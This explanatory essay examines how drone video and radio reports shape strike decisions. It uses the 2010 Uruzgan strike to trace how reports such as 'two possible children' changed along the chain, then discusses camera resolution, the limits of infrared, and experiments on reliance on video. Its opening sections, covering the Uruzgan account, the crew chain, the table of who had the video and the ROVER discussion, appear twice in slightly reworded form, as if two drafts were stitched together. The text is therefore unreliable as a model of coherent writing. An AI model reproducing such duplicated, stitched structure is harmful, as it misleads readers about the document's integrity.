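# Human judgement and machine-made images in drone targeting

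## How does a drone's picture reach the person who decides to strike?

A military drone is an aircraft with no one on board. Its cameras and other sensors send pictures to people elsewhere, who use them to watch over troops, follow suspects and choose targets. Aerial visuals are the still images, infrared images and live video from sensors on drones and other aircraft. People who approve strikes often know little about a place and its people beyond what these visuals show, and some never see the visuals. On 21 February 2010, a US Army captain in the village of Khod, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, had to judge whether three vehicles in the mountains were bringing Taliban fighters to attack his force. A Predator drone followed the vehicles for three and a half hours, but the captain saw neither the vehicles nor the video and relied only on what others told him by radio. He cleared a strike,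 and helicopters killed up to 23 civilians and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

Few strikes are as well documented as this one. The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011) reproduces the crew's conversations, which the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* is the first part of a long essay that reconstructs the night from the Army's investigation file. The US Air Force retired the Predator in 2018, so some of the equipment is outdated, but the file shows in detail who told what to whom.

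### From the aircraft to the crew and the screeners

A crew at Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan, launched the Predator over a direct radio link and then handed it to a second crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The video then travelled by satellite to Ramstein Air Base in Germany, and from there to Creech by fibre-optic cable under the Atlantic and across the United States. At Creech, a pilot and a sensor operator sat side by side. The pilot flew the aircraft and spoke on the radio, while the sensor operator aimed the cameras. A third crew member, the mission intelligence coordinator, followed the text messages from everyone else.

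The same video went to a team of screeners at Hurlburt Field in Florida. Screeners are analysts, often far from the crew, who watch the video and report what it shows. HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes a coordinator in charge of two screeners, the senior of whom was a civilian contractor from the defence company SAIC. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) reports that the general who investigated the strike had not expected to find a contractor in such a central role.

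Holder, Minor and Mair (2018), in *Targeting Legality*, put the full staff of a single 24-hour US drone patrol at 180 to 200, including launch crews, technicians and analysts of other signals. Most of them have no say in the decision to fire.

### Who had the video and who had a description

The people involved at Khod worked from very different material. The table is based on the next two parts of the Geographical Imaginations essay, *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) and *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

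| Who | Where | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, sensor operator, coordinator | Nevada | The best copy of the video, text chat, radio from the ground |
| Screeners | Florida | A poorer copy of the video, text chat |
| Special forces command post | Kandahar | The video on a giant screen, text chat, the captain's reports |
| Crew of a gunship, until 05:34 | Over the area | Their own infrared sensors, radio, a chat link that kept dropping out |
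| Air controller and captain | Khod | Radio and intercepted Taliban talk, with no video and no chat |
| Helicopter crews | Flying in from their base | A briefing and the controller's description, then their own view |

An observation passed through four people before it reached the captain, who would act on it. A screener who noticed something typed it into a chat room. The coordinator in Nevada read the message aloud, and the pilot decided how to word it for the radio. The air controller, an Air Force sergeant who was the captain's link to the aircraft, then told the captain.

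Reports changed slightly as they were passed on. At 05:34 the screeners reported a possible weapon on a man in the pickup. The pilot radioed a possible weapon, then asked the controller to "read back possible rifle". At 05:38 the screeners wrote that two children were at one of the other vehicles, but on the radio these became "two possible children". The pilot later told investigators that he would call something "possible" when the crew were unsure of a screener's report. The screeners had not expressed that doubt, however, and the captain could not tell whose it was. Three minutes after the report of children, the crew thought they saw a scuffle in the pickup, and the pilot reported a "potential use of human shields" without asking the screeners.

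Information also passed from the controller to the aircraft. At 05:12, well before anyone had reported a child, he had told the aircraft that the people with the vehicles were believed to be "bad". He based this largely on radio intercepts in which Taliban fighters talked of gathering for an attack. People who could not see the picture were thus telling those watching it what it probably showed. The controller still wanted positive identification, the judgement, reached before a strike, that a person or object is a lawful target. Geographical Imaginations points out that, in practice, most of those involved took this to mean spotting enough weapons.

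The captain had no video because his team had left its portable receiver, the ROVER, behind. It was poorly suited to a force travelling on small all-terrain vehicles, and another controller testified that its picture cut in and out and that its screen reflected too much sunlight. The captain also reasoned that the drone came with analysts who had a much larger screen. The Nevada crew did not know about this choice. It seems the gunship's commander didn't either, because at one point he asked the controller how his imagery looked and got no reply.

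The command post at Kandahar had the video, but its commander said his staff relied more on the written chat than on "our scratchy picture", so I would not give too much importance to the missing screen alone.

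## How does a drone's picture reach the person who decides to strike?

A military drone has nobody on board, and its cameras and other sensors send pictures to people elsewhere, who use them to watch over troops, follow suspects and choose targets. Still images, infrared images and live video from drones and other aircraft are called aerial visuals. People who approve strikes often know a place and the people in it through little else, and some never see the pictures themselves. On 21 February 2010, a US Army captain in the village of Khod, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, had to judge whether three vehicles in the mountains were bringing Taliban fighters to attack his force. A Predator drone followed the vehicles for three and a half hours, but the captain saw neither the vehicles nor the video and relied on what other people told him by radio. He cleared a strike, and helicopters killed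 up to 23 civilians and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

Few strikes are as well documented as this one. The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011) reproduces the crew's conversations, which the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* is the first part of a long essay that reconstructs the night from the Army's investigation file. The US Air Force retired the Predator in 2018, so some of the equipment is now obsolete, but the file shows in detail who told what to whom.

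### From the aircraft to the crew and the screeners

A crew at Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan, launched the Predator over a direct radio link and then handed it to a second crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. After the handover, the video travelled by satellite to Ramstein Air Base in Germany, then by fibre-optic cable under the Atlantic and across the United States. At Creech, the pilot flew the aircraft and spoke on the radio, while the sensor operator sat alongside and aimed the cameras. A third crew member, the mission intelligence coordinator, followed the text messages from everyone else.

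The same video went to a team of screeners at Hurlburt Field in Florida. Screeners are analysts, often far from the crew, who watch the video and report what it shows. HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes a coordinator in charge of two screeners, the senior of whom was a civilian contractor from the defence company SAIC. The general who investigated the strike had not expected to find a contractor in such a central role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011).

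These few people are part of a much larger staff. *Targeting Legality* (Holder, Minor and Mair, 2018) puts it at 180 to 200 people for a single 24-hour US drone patrol, including launch crews, maintenance crews and analysts of intercepted signals.

### Who had the video and who had a description

The people involved at Khod worked from very different material. The table is based on Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) and *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the next two parts of the essay.

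| Who | Where | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, sensor operator, coordinator | Nevada | The best copy of the video, text chat, radio from the ground |
| Screeners | Florida | A poorer copy of the video, text chat |
| Special forces command post | Kandahar | The video on a giant screen, text chat, the captain's reports |
| Crew of a gunship, until 05:34 | Over the area | Their own infrared sensors, radio, a chat link that kept dropping out |
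| Air controller and captain | Khod | Radio and intercepted Taliban talk, with no video and no chat |
| Helicopter crews | Flying in from their base | A briefing and the controller's description, then their own view |

An observation could pass through four people before it reached the captain, who would act on it. A screener who noticed something typed it into a chat room, and a crew member in Nevada read the message aloud. The pilot chose how to word it over the radio to the air controller, an Air Force sergeant, who told the captain.

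The wording of reports changed slightly as they were passed on. At 05:34 the screeners reported a possible weapon on a man in the pickup, and the pilot passed this on and asked the controller to "read back possible rifle". At 05:38 the screeners wrote that two children were at the other vehicle. On the radio these became "two possible children". The pilot later told the investigators that he would call something "possible" when the crew were unsure of a screener's report. The screeners had not expressed that doubt, and the captain could not know whose doubt it was. Three minutes after the report about the children, the crew thought they saw a scuffle in the pickup, and the pilot reported a "potential use of human shields" without asking the screeners.

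People who could not see the picture also told those watching it what it probably showed. At 05:12, well before anyone had reported a child, the controller told both aircraft that "we believe they are bad", largely because of radio intercepts in which Taliban fighters talked of gathering for an attack. He still wanted positive identification, the judgement, reached before a strike, that a person or object is a lawful target. In practice, as Geographical Imaginations points out, most of those involved took this to mean spotting enough weapons.

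The captain had no video because his team had chosen not to bring a ROVER, a portable receiver for it. The device was poorly suited to a force on small all-terrain vehicles, and another controller testified that its picture came and went and that the screen reflected like a mirror in sunlight. The captain also reasoned that the drone came with analysts who had a far bigger screen. The Nevada crew did not know about this choice. It seems the gunship's commander didn't either, because at one point he asked the controller how his imagery was looking and got no reply.

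The missing chat may have mattered more than the missing video. The command post at Kandahar had both, and its commander said his staff relied more on the written messages than on "our scratchy picture". With a receiver, the captain could have read that the screeners had written "children", not "possible children".

The US Air Force learned early in the Afghan war that describing a target without sharing the picture could go badly. In one mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the attempt to talk a gunship onto its target "became a screaming match" between its crew and the people who could see the Predator's video. An early ROVER, a video receiver weighing nearly 50 pounds, then gave front-line troops a live picture for the first time, according to the magazine. The US Army has since gone further with its Gray Eagle drone. *The Disposition of Drones*, in Places Journal, describes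 an arrangement in which the crew work close to the fighting, image analysts share a room with commanders, and soldiers can watch the video on a rugged tablet and steer the camera.

The long chain persisted elsewhere. In 2011 a Predator strike in Helmand province mistakenly killed two Americans. The mission involved people at four sites besides the platoon under fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*. An analyst in Indiana typed "3 friendlies in FOV", as the Press Herald reports, and the message went through a base in California to the crew in Nevada. FOV is the field of view, the area a sensor covers at one moment.

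### The lawyer and the commander

Holder and colleagues write that military lawyers take part in every stage of US drone strikes. Their advice is based on three rules. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects. Precaution requires them to take whatever steps are feasible to check a target and spare civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A lawyer far from the scene can apply these rules only to the information passed along the chain.

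At Khod, the drone's pictures did not reach a lawyer in time to help. According to Geographical Imaginations, the captain could have got advice from the special forces command posts at Kandahar and Bagram, but the duty officers there did not contact a lawyer during the night. Holder and colleagues, however, count a military lawyer among the people involved. The two accounts can both be right if the lawyer joined after dawn.

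The decision therefore rested with the captain. He would have needed approval from higher up to strike a particular wanted leader, but he could act alone against an imminent threat to his own troops. He needed situation awareness, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next, but U.S. Forces Afghanistan found that he had no clear understanding of who was in the vehicles, where they were heading or what they were likely to do. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the helicopter crews had set out believing that troops were already under attack, and stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothing and realised that there were women and children below.

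### One pilot with goggles

The first-person-view drones that both sides fly in Ukraine are much smaller, with four propellers and an explosive charge of up to 1.5 kilograms. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's forward camera and flies it straight into the target. Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million of these drones a year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. In the simplest case, one person sees the target, judges it and attacks within minutes. Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a first-person-view drone team, writes in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that a strike takes about 15 minutes from request to impact in the best conditions.

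Salinas and LeVay (2025), in *Military Revolutions from the Spanish Tercio to First-Person View Drones*, argue that first-person view drones have given infantry squads the surveillance and precision strikes that once belonged to highly trained air force pilots on secure bases. Jajcay is sceptical that this is a revolution, and he describes pilots who worked with others. Higher command requested the sorties, and a navigator, who usually saw both the drone's video and other reconnaissance, talked the pilot towards the target. Most sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit, so someone else had normally judged the target first.

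Still, the person steering the weapon sees the video, and nobody has to turn it into words first. The pilot has less time to look, though, because these drones cannot really hover or linger, so there is little chance to circle while a colleague reviews the recording. The radio link often fails close to the ground, so the pilot may climb, point the drone at the target and let momentum carry it there, with no control over the last stretch. Jajcay counted 43 percent of launched sorties as hits on the correct target, but gives no separate figure for drones that struck the wrong people or things.

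### Krebs's "avatars"

In 2023, the legal scholar Shiri Krebs proposed a general account of how strike decisions go wrong, based on three kinds of limits. Technical limits come from the equipment. A sensor covers only some places for some of the time, may not record colour or sound, and can break down. Cognitive limits come from the viewer and would apply to any source of information. The main example is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in a way that fits what one already believes.

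Human-technical limits arise, or get worse, when people and machines work together. Krebs counts salience and automation bias among these limits. Salience is the power of some information to draw attention away from other information. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. It matters more with a decision-support system, which is software that gathers, labels or ranks information for a person who then decides. Krebs adds that people who rely on sensors lose some of their own skill at judging a scene, and that the view from above strips the people below of individuality.

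The sensor misses details, the viewer fills them in with what he or she expects, and the vivid picture draws attention away from reports that might have corrected the error. According to Krebs, the result is "avatars" that replace the real people and conditions on the ground, with no effective way to refute them. A more neutral term is "virtual representation", meaning the picture of people and places that decision-makers build from aerial visuals and displays. In an earlier Articles of War post, *Through the Drone Looking Glass*, Krebs called this representation "imperfect, yet highly persuasive".

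The evidence comes from four mistaken strikes by US and Israeli forces, including the 2021 Kabul drone strike. Krebs acknowledges that the sample leaves out decisions that went well. It can therefore show how mistakes happen, but not how often.

Uruzgan was not one of the four cases, and it fits the model only in part. The captain's avatar consisted of words, so no vivid image can have captured his attention. He never saw the video and had to trust other people's interpretations of it. The claim about refutation holds for the travellers, who heard an aircraft when they stopped to pray but could not see it, and who had no idea that anyone suspected them. It is too strong for the screeners, who contradicted the crew in writing within minutes, although their way of objecting worked badly.

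Aerial video supplies essential information, including about civilians near a target, and Krebs does not conclude that armed forces would decide better without it. Krebs proposes making the video's blind spots clear to the people who rely on it and reporting disagreements about its meaning to whoever decides whether to strike.

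## What can a drone's sensors show, and what do they leave out?

Some of these blind spots come from a trade-off between detail and field of view. A digital picture has a fixed number of pixels, so zooming in shows more detail but less ground. Crews compare the zoomed-in view to "looking through a soda straw". Queisner (2017), in *'Looking Through a Soda Straw'*, takes the phrase from a study of crews who flew the Reaper, a larger drone than the Predator. The Reaper's turret contains a daylight camera, an infrared sensor and a device that amplifies faint light, and all three have this trade-off.

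### Width against detail

If a drone is 5 km in a straight line from the people its crew are watching, a 1-degree camera view covers a scene about 87 metres wide, and a 20-degree view covers about 1,760 metres. The width is twice the distance multiplied by the tangent of half the viewing angle. In an infrared picture 1,280 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 7 centimetres in the narrower view and 1.4 metres in the wider one. Both settings are realistic, because the turret described in L3Harris' data page *WESCAM MX-25D* has an infrared picture of this width and zooms from 21.7 degrees to 0.58.

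The wide view covers about 400 times as much ground as the narrow one, so a crew would need about 400 separate frames to search all of it in the finer detail.

The drone also looks down at an angle, which makes standing people look shorter. From 60 degrees above the horizontal, they appear half as tall on the screen. The table shows how tall a 1.75-metre adult and a 1.35-metre child appear. Its last row uses the narrowest daylight field of view that L3Harris' *WESCAM MX-20D* lists, for a smaller turret that drones can carry.

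| View at 5 km | Width of scene | Size of one pixel | Adult's height | Child's height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees | 1,760 m | 1.4 m | 0.6 pixels | 0.5 pixels |
| 1 degree | 87 m | 7 cm | 13 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 0.13 degrees, daylight only | 11 m | 0.9 cm | 99 pixels | 76 pixels |

The daylight image is sharp enough to show a good deal about a person, but it covers little more than a car and whoever is standing next to it.

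In the 1-degree view, the adult spans only three pixels more than the child. If the drone circled to a steeper position, 67 degrees above the horizontal, the adult would span 10 pixels too, as would an adult who stooped a little. Israeli forces killed four boys on a Gaza beach in 2014, and the Israeli government later maintained that the forces could not have recognised them as children.

Older equipment showed even less detail. The Predator's narrowest infrared view was 0.6 by 0.8 degrees, according to Raytheon's data sheet for the drone's turret, *AN/AAS-52 Multi-Spectral Targeting System* (2005). *Drone, Inc*, a critical report by the campaign group CorpWatch, puts the standard Predator video at 512 by 480 pixels. If the infrared picture had the same resolution, the adult in the example would span about eight pixels and the child six.

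Small drones make up for poorer cameras by flying closer. One experiment in *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) used video from a small aircraft whose camera had a 76-degree view and a resolution of 380 lines. That works out at roughly 40 centimetres per line at 100 metres, and 4 centimetres at 10 metres.

An analyst can work out an object's size from its width in pixels only if they know its distance from the camera. Bellingcat's *Isn’t That A Balloon?* (2023) examines a US Defense Department video of an unidentified flying object. A stretch of wall in the video was about 11 metres long and spanned 337 pixels, or 3.3 centimetres per pixel. The object spanned 13 pixels, so it would have been 43 centimetres wide if it had been on the ground. It was in the air, closer to the camera, so it could have been smaller. People on the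 ground are easier to measure because the drone can find its distance from them with a laser.

All these counts are for a perfect picture. In practice, the lens and the air blur fine detail, and so does movement of the camera or the person. Compression, which shrinks the video to fit the radio link, tends to discard small, faint details first. Jerry Smith, whose son was one of the two Americans killed in the 2011 Helmand strike, later watched the drone's video. According to CorpWatch, he saw "three blobs in really dark shadows" and could not tell that they were human.

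### Detection, recognition and identification

Whether 13 pixels are enough depends on what the observer needs to know. Imaging specialists distinguish several levels of detail. Detection means establishing that an object is present. Recognition means telling what class it belongs to, such as a house, a truck or a man. Identification means describing it as precisely as the observer's knowledge allows, for example as a pickup truck or a policeman.

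The classic measure of what each level requires comes from John Johnson, who worked at a US Army laboratory in Virginia. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) describes the experiments he presented in 1958. Johnson moved a target away until trained observers could only just detect it. He then showed them a pattern of bars at the same distance and made the bars thinner until the observers could no longer tell them apart. The requirement for detection was the number of line pairs, each one dark bar and one light, that fitted across the target's smallest dimension. He repeated the procedure for the other levels.

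For a standing soldier, Johnson found that observers needed 1.5 line pairs for detection, 3.8 for recognition and 8 for identification. In 1974 he and Walter Lawson stressed that such figures were averages that gave a 50 percent chance of success. They also extended the method to infrared, with a simple formula:

N = f × h / R

Here N is the number of line pairs across the target, h is the target's smallest dimension in metres, R is its distance in kilometres, and f is the finest pattern the viewer can resolve with the equipment, in line pairs per milliradian. A milliradian is the angle that one metre covers at a distance of one kilometre. A line pair needs at least two pixels, so the 1-degree view can resolve at most about 37 line pairs per milliradian. For a person half a metre wide at 5 km, N is 37 × 0.5 / 5, or 3.7.

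By this measure, the crew in the example should easily detect that something is there. They would have roughly an even chance of recognising it as a person, but less than half the detail needed for identification. The larger L3Harris turret at its narrowest setting would give 6.3 line pairs in infrared, still short of the 8 required. The narrow daylight view would give 28.

Higher image resolution alone cannot provide positive identification in the military sense, because a picture sharp enough to show a man holding a rifle does not show whose side he is on.

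Johnson's thresholds are less precise than they look. He used models in a laboratory, and Donohue complains that he published neither the individual measurements nor the observers' qualifications. The thresholds also depend heavily on how cluttered the scene is. In later experiments by David Schmieder and colleagues, observers needed 0.5 line pairs for an even chance of detecting a target in a plain scene, but 2.5 in a cluttered one. They needed 5 for an 80 percent chance in heavy clutter, which is more than the 1-degree view provides for a human target.

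Later, in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, Vollmerhausen and Jacobs called the Johnson criteria themselves "fundamentally flawed" because they depend only on the finest detail a viewer can resolve and ignore how clearly coarser detail comes through. *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric* explains that the US Army's night vision laboratory adopted the targeting task performance metric as a replacement. The old criteria are still useful for showing how far apart the levels are, but I would not use them to predict what a particular crew could see. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, found little testing of how much people differ from one another.

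Manufacturers' claims about a camera's range need similar care. The NATO standard for comparing infrared cameras used a tank seen from the front, and *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects* (2012) argues this target is out of date now that armed forces want to identify people. A camera that can identify a tank at a given distance may show a person at the same distance as a smudge.

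Analysts use a separate scale for video, which rates it by the tasks it can support. CorpWatch gives the early Predators a rating of 5, enough to watch over troops in a vehicle but not to identify them. Telling a man from a woman or child requires an 8, and following a person who is firing an assault rifle requires an 8.5. CorpWatch says only the newer turrets come close to an 8.

### What infrared loses

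The infrared cameras that drones use at night measure the heat radiation that surfaces give off and display it, usually in shades of grey. They need no light and work through smoke and haze. But they do not record visible colour, so a painted emblem, such as the red cross on a hospital roof, can disappear if the paint is as warm as the surface around it. The images also lack the shading and colour by which people recognise faces, and at 7 centimetres per pixel a face is only two or three pixels wide.

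In the Uruzgan transcript, one of the people watching remarked after the strike that the travellers had worn "all black" at every stop and that colour had appeared only afterwards. Infrared could explain this during the hours of darkness. Someone else suggested that the women and children had never got out of the vehicles. Both explanations could be true, and both describe information that the video did not contain.

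Heat can also suggest objects that are not there. Earlier that night, the pilot wondered whether a man had put down a rifle. The sensor operator replied that it was "maybe just a warm spot from where he was sitting". He added that he had only ever been able to see rifles when people moved them, slung them over their shoulders or fired them. Geographical Imaginations' *A landscape of interferences* summarises a study that treats movement as the key to distinguishing objects from the patterns of heat around them. Movement therefore helps a viewer notice a person, but it also blurs the details needed to identify them.

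Mark McCurley, a former drone pilot who strongly supports the Predator, recalled a junior analyst who mistook a cigarette for the flash of a gun. CorpWatch, which cites his account, adds that hot days and the many heat sources in a city can confuse the sensor, and that a well-placed blanket can hide a person's warmth. It also quotes the media scholar Lisa Parks, who argues that "seeing according to temperature turns everyone into a potential suspect or target". Infrared does remove many of the differences between people, but whether this makes viewers more suspicious is a psychological question that the camera's limits alone cannot settle.

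Weapons are also hard to identify in daylight video. Heather Linebaugh, a former US Air Force imagery analyst, wrote in 2013 that the video was usually too unclear to show a weapon even in perfect weather, and that what looked like one might be a shovel. She was describing the equipment of those years, and newer camera turrets give a much sharper picture when zoomed in.

### Walls, silence and the radio link

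Aerial video can show what troops on the ground cannot see. CorpWatch quotes an Air Force lieutenant who described warning soldiers about three men behind a wall, and calling for a halt to a strike because a child had come out of a building.

How much a wall hides depends on the viewing angle. From 60 degrees above the horizontal, a 3-metre wall hides a strip of ground about 1.7 metres wide behind it. From 30 degrees, the strip is 5.2 metres wide, but the adult in the 1-degree view spans 22 pixels instead of 13. It is therefore hard for a crew to see into the courtyard and get a better view of the people at the same time.

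No camera angle shows what is under a roof or a dense tree canopy. Infrared cameras don't show it either, because they register the temperature of the outer surface. In January 2015, a US strike in North Waziristan, Pakistan, killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. According to CorpWatch, officials had more than 400 hours of video and had used heat sensors to check for anyone hidden in the compound. They expected four people, then watched as others pulled six bodies from the wreckage. CorpWatch finds the failure surprising on a winter night, when a warm body should stand out. It seems less surprising if the captors kept the hostages indoors or underground.

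Drone video also usually has no sound. A microphone on an aircraft 5 km away would pick up little besides the aircraft's own noise, so the crew cannot hear a child's voice, an argument or gunfire.

The radio link also limits what analysts can see. Data take about a second to travel from the United States to a drone over Yemen, according to CorpWatch. In that time a car at 50 km/h moves 14 metres, more than the width of the narrowest daylight view. Rain, dust and mountains can interrupt the signal, and other users compete for satellite capacity. CorpWatch says that showing an object the size of an AK-47 takes 45 megabits per second, while the early Predators sent 1 to 3 and the Reapers no more than 10. The 45-megabit figure can only be approximate, since the rate needed depends on the width of the view and how well the compression works, but it helps explain why better cameras did not always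 improve the images analysts received.

Equipment can fail without affecting the picture. In March 2013 a US defence agency studied a week of data from 80 surveillance aircraft, many of them drones, and found that only two in three supplied location data. Without it, an analyst may see a house clearly but not know which house it is. Even working systems could be wrong by up to 20 metres. People on the ground can also lose the video altogether. The gunship that attacked a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 could no longer transmit its pictures after a fault in flight.

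### Outside the frame

A frozen or broken picture is easy to notice, but most other gaps are harder to spot because they look like ordinary ground. Each pixel records an average of everything within it, so a child in the 20-degree view blends into the soil, and the ground can look empty.

Viewers can tell just as little from the edge of the picture. The video fills the same screen whether it covers 11 metres or 1,760, and it shows no trace of anyone who has walked out of view. If three vehicles split up, a single narrow view can follow only one of them. Queisner describes a cockpit design that surrounds the small live picture with a 120-degree computer-generated landscape, but people are still visible only where the camera is pointing.

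Training may make the edge of the picture harder to notice. Instructors told new Reaper sensor operators to "become the camera", and experienced operators leaned in their seats as if to look around an object. The instructors believed that this sense of being there helped operators concentrate and notice changes. But an operator in Nevada who leans sideways still sees the same picture, while a person at the scene could glance sideways and see someone approaching.

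Viewers also miss things inside the frame. The researcher Herschel Self, whose findings Donohue reports, observed that people searching an image keep returning to likely places and avoid those they have already dismissed. They sometimes forget which areas they have searched and assume they have covered them all. Targets in unlikely places could go unnoticed for minutes, even when large and clear enough to recognise at once.

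A crew preparing to strike has reason to stay zoomed in because the narrow view offers the best chance of identifying the target. It also leaves the least time to notice anyone else coming into the picture. In the 1-degree view, a person running at 5 metres per second gets from the edge of the picture to the centre in under nine seconds, and a car at 50 km/h takes about three.

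## Why do people take the picture for the situation?

A drone crew cannot see outside the camera's frame, but it can ask screeners, troops on the ground and analysts of intercepted radio traffic, who may know something the camera missed. Critics of aerial surveillance argue that a live picture makes people less likely to use these other sources. Their argument combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is overweighting, in which people give the picture more weight than its reliability warrants. The second, a stronger claim, is narrowed search, in which people who have a picture stop looking for other information. The third and strongest is discarding, in which people receive a report that contradicts the picture and disregard the report.

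A more prominent display could be enough if a commander never opened a message, but it would probably change little if the commander read the message and decided that the video was right.

### Eight commanders and a chemical fire

The experiment closest to the problem involved firefighting. In *Seeing is believing?*, McGuirl, Sarter and Woods (2008) asked eight incident commanders, who direct emergency responses, to manage a simulated fire at a petrochemical plant using a simulated live drone feed and spoken and written reports. Nearly all the commanders missed important changes that other sources reported but the video did not show. They searched less widely for information, did little to check one source against another and considered fewer explanations of events. A 2009 journal article, *Effects of Real-time Imaging on Decision-Making in a Simulated Incident Command Task*, covers the same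 eight commanders, so it is not a replication.

McGuirl and colleagues concluded that the commanders trusted the video too much. Their observations most directly support narrowed search. Overweighting would explain it, but so would lack of time, since a commander may know that the written reports matter and still not get round to reading them. The experiment does not show that the commanders discarded reports that contradicted the video, because they may never have taken in the missing information, even though they could have found it.

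Eight people in one exercise are weak evidence for a general rule. They all had the video, so we can't tell how many of the changes they would have missed without it. Some might have searched narrowly anyway. Sallis, Catherwood and colleagues (2022), in *Situation Awareness and Habitual or Resting Bias*, report that fire and rescue staff differ in how much information they accept in simulated incidents, and that some accept only a limited amount despite their expertise. McGuirl and colleagues also deliberately put important changes where the camera could not show them. "Nearly all" describes how commanders performed under those conditions and doesn't measure how often drone video misleads people at real fires.

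In *What's the best use of drones during large scale incidents?*, an appeal on the research crowdfunding site Experiment, McGuirl later called the study "preliminary" and wrote that it "clearly needs to be followed up". The plan was to start by interviewing at least four incident commanders for 16 hours in total. Three backers gave $204, or 12 percent of the target. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with drone crews or screeners, who work with video every day and may know its failings better than a fire commander does, or may have come to trust it more.

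### When video helps and when it gets in the way

Experiments with other tasks give mixed results. In *Close Target Reconnaissance* (2017), Oron-Gilad and Parmet sent 22 men on a 2 km patrol through a mock town used for military training, where they encountered civilians, suspects and improvised bombs. All the men had a handheld display with a map of the route, and one of the two groups also received video from a robot vehicle 20 to 50 metres ahead. The men with video were slower to get their bearings and to respond to threats. They also reported a higher workload, more frustration and more trouble dividing their attention between the display and their surroundings.

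Oron-Gilad and Parmet attribute some of this to the unfamiliar equipment and their study design. The camera was also on the ground, and a soldier looking into an eyepiece while walking down a street faces a difficulty that a screener at a desk does not. The result shows that video can compete for attention, which is one way narrowed search could begin, but not that the men believed the video over their own eyes.

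Video was more useful to sea rescuers. Granholm and Grote (2022), in *Evaluating the effect of live-streamed video from accident sites in maritime SAR*, worked with 23 members of the Swedish Sea Rescue Society at three stations near Gothenburg. The researchers put dummies in the water or on the shore to represent a kayaker in distress and filmed some of them with a drone. Each station answered two calls, and for one of them the rescuers could watch the recording on a tablet before setting out. Granholm and Grote concluded from the rescuers' actions and conversations that video could give them more control, meaning that they could anticipate and plan instead of just reacting.

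The size of the benefit is uncertain because the two calls at each station involved different places and the researchers themselves judged how much control the crews had. But the finding is compatible with the chemical fire, since the rescuers' video showed the person they were looking for, while the fire commanders' video left out changes they needed to know about. The picture also tends to contain what matters when people search a building. In an experiment on police searches, a single drone slowed the operation but helped people miss fewer targets.

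People do not always prefer the view from above either. *Is more information better?* compared aerial video alone with a display that combined aerial and ground video, for soldiers on foot. According to Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Helping U.S. Army Improve Intelligence Gathering*, participants were better at identifying things and working out where they were with the combined display, and they generally preferred the ground video. This is evidence against a special faith in aerial images, but both sources were video, so it does not show whether people would have valued a written report as much as the ground video.

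The claim about discarding is the hardest of the three to test, because the researcher has to make sure that people have noticed the contradiction. *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis by Andersson and Othman (2026), comes fairly close to testing it. Its 33 participants supervised a simulated robot vehicle carrying supplies while a drone flew ahead of it. Half the time, the drone's view conflicted with the vehicle's own sensors. Conflict made participants more likely to take manual control, and they did not take significantly longer to decide. They still valued the drone's view for the overview and sense of safety it gave them.

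The participants in these experiments responded to the contradiction, which counts against the idea that people generally discard contradictory information. But taking manual control may have spared them from deciding which machine to believe, and no person was telling them that the picture was wrong. The crew at Khod came closer to discarding such information than anyone in these experiments when they received the screeners' report of children and passed it on as "possible children".

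### Why one source can seem enough

Giving people more information can fail to correct narrowed search, even when all of it is relevant. At the US Army Research Laboratory, 24 civilian employees played a game in which they sent four units across a map to capture hidden targets. They received one, five or nine written reports about each target's position. Each report had a 50 percent chance of being right, and a wrong one was off by a single square. Players could therefore learn more by combining reports. For example, if one report put the target at C7 and another at C9, it had to be at C8.

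The players took about 19 seconds per target with one report and about 21 seconds with five or nine, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A computer program that combined the same reports perfectly became much faster when it had more of them, so the extra reports contained useful information that the players did not use.

In a second experiment with 28 pairs of students, one player read the reports and marked likely positions while the other moved the units. Showing both players everything did not make them significantly faster, and it lowered their ratings of their situation awareness from 3.32 to 3.04 out of 4, and their trust in each other from 3.76 to 3.42. The awareness ratings may reflect confidence more than actual awareness, since the researchers asked players how well they thought they understood the game but did not test them on it.

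The pairs also had two sources of reports, one right 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Pairs took 13.2 seconds per target on average without labels for the two sources and 11.2 seconds with correct labels, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers swapped the labels, the time rose to 17.0 seconds. At least in this game, misleading pairs about which source to trust changed their times more than informing them correctly did.

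All of this involved text on a simple map, so it isn't evidence that pictures mislead, but it does suggest why a sensible person might settle for one source. Combining reports takes effort, and if that effort brings no visible gain, watching the video and ignoring the other reports is an understandable shortcut.

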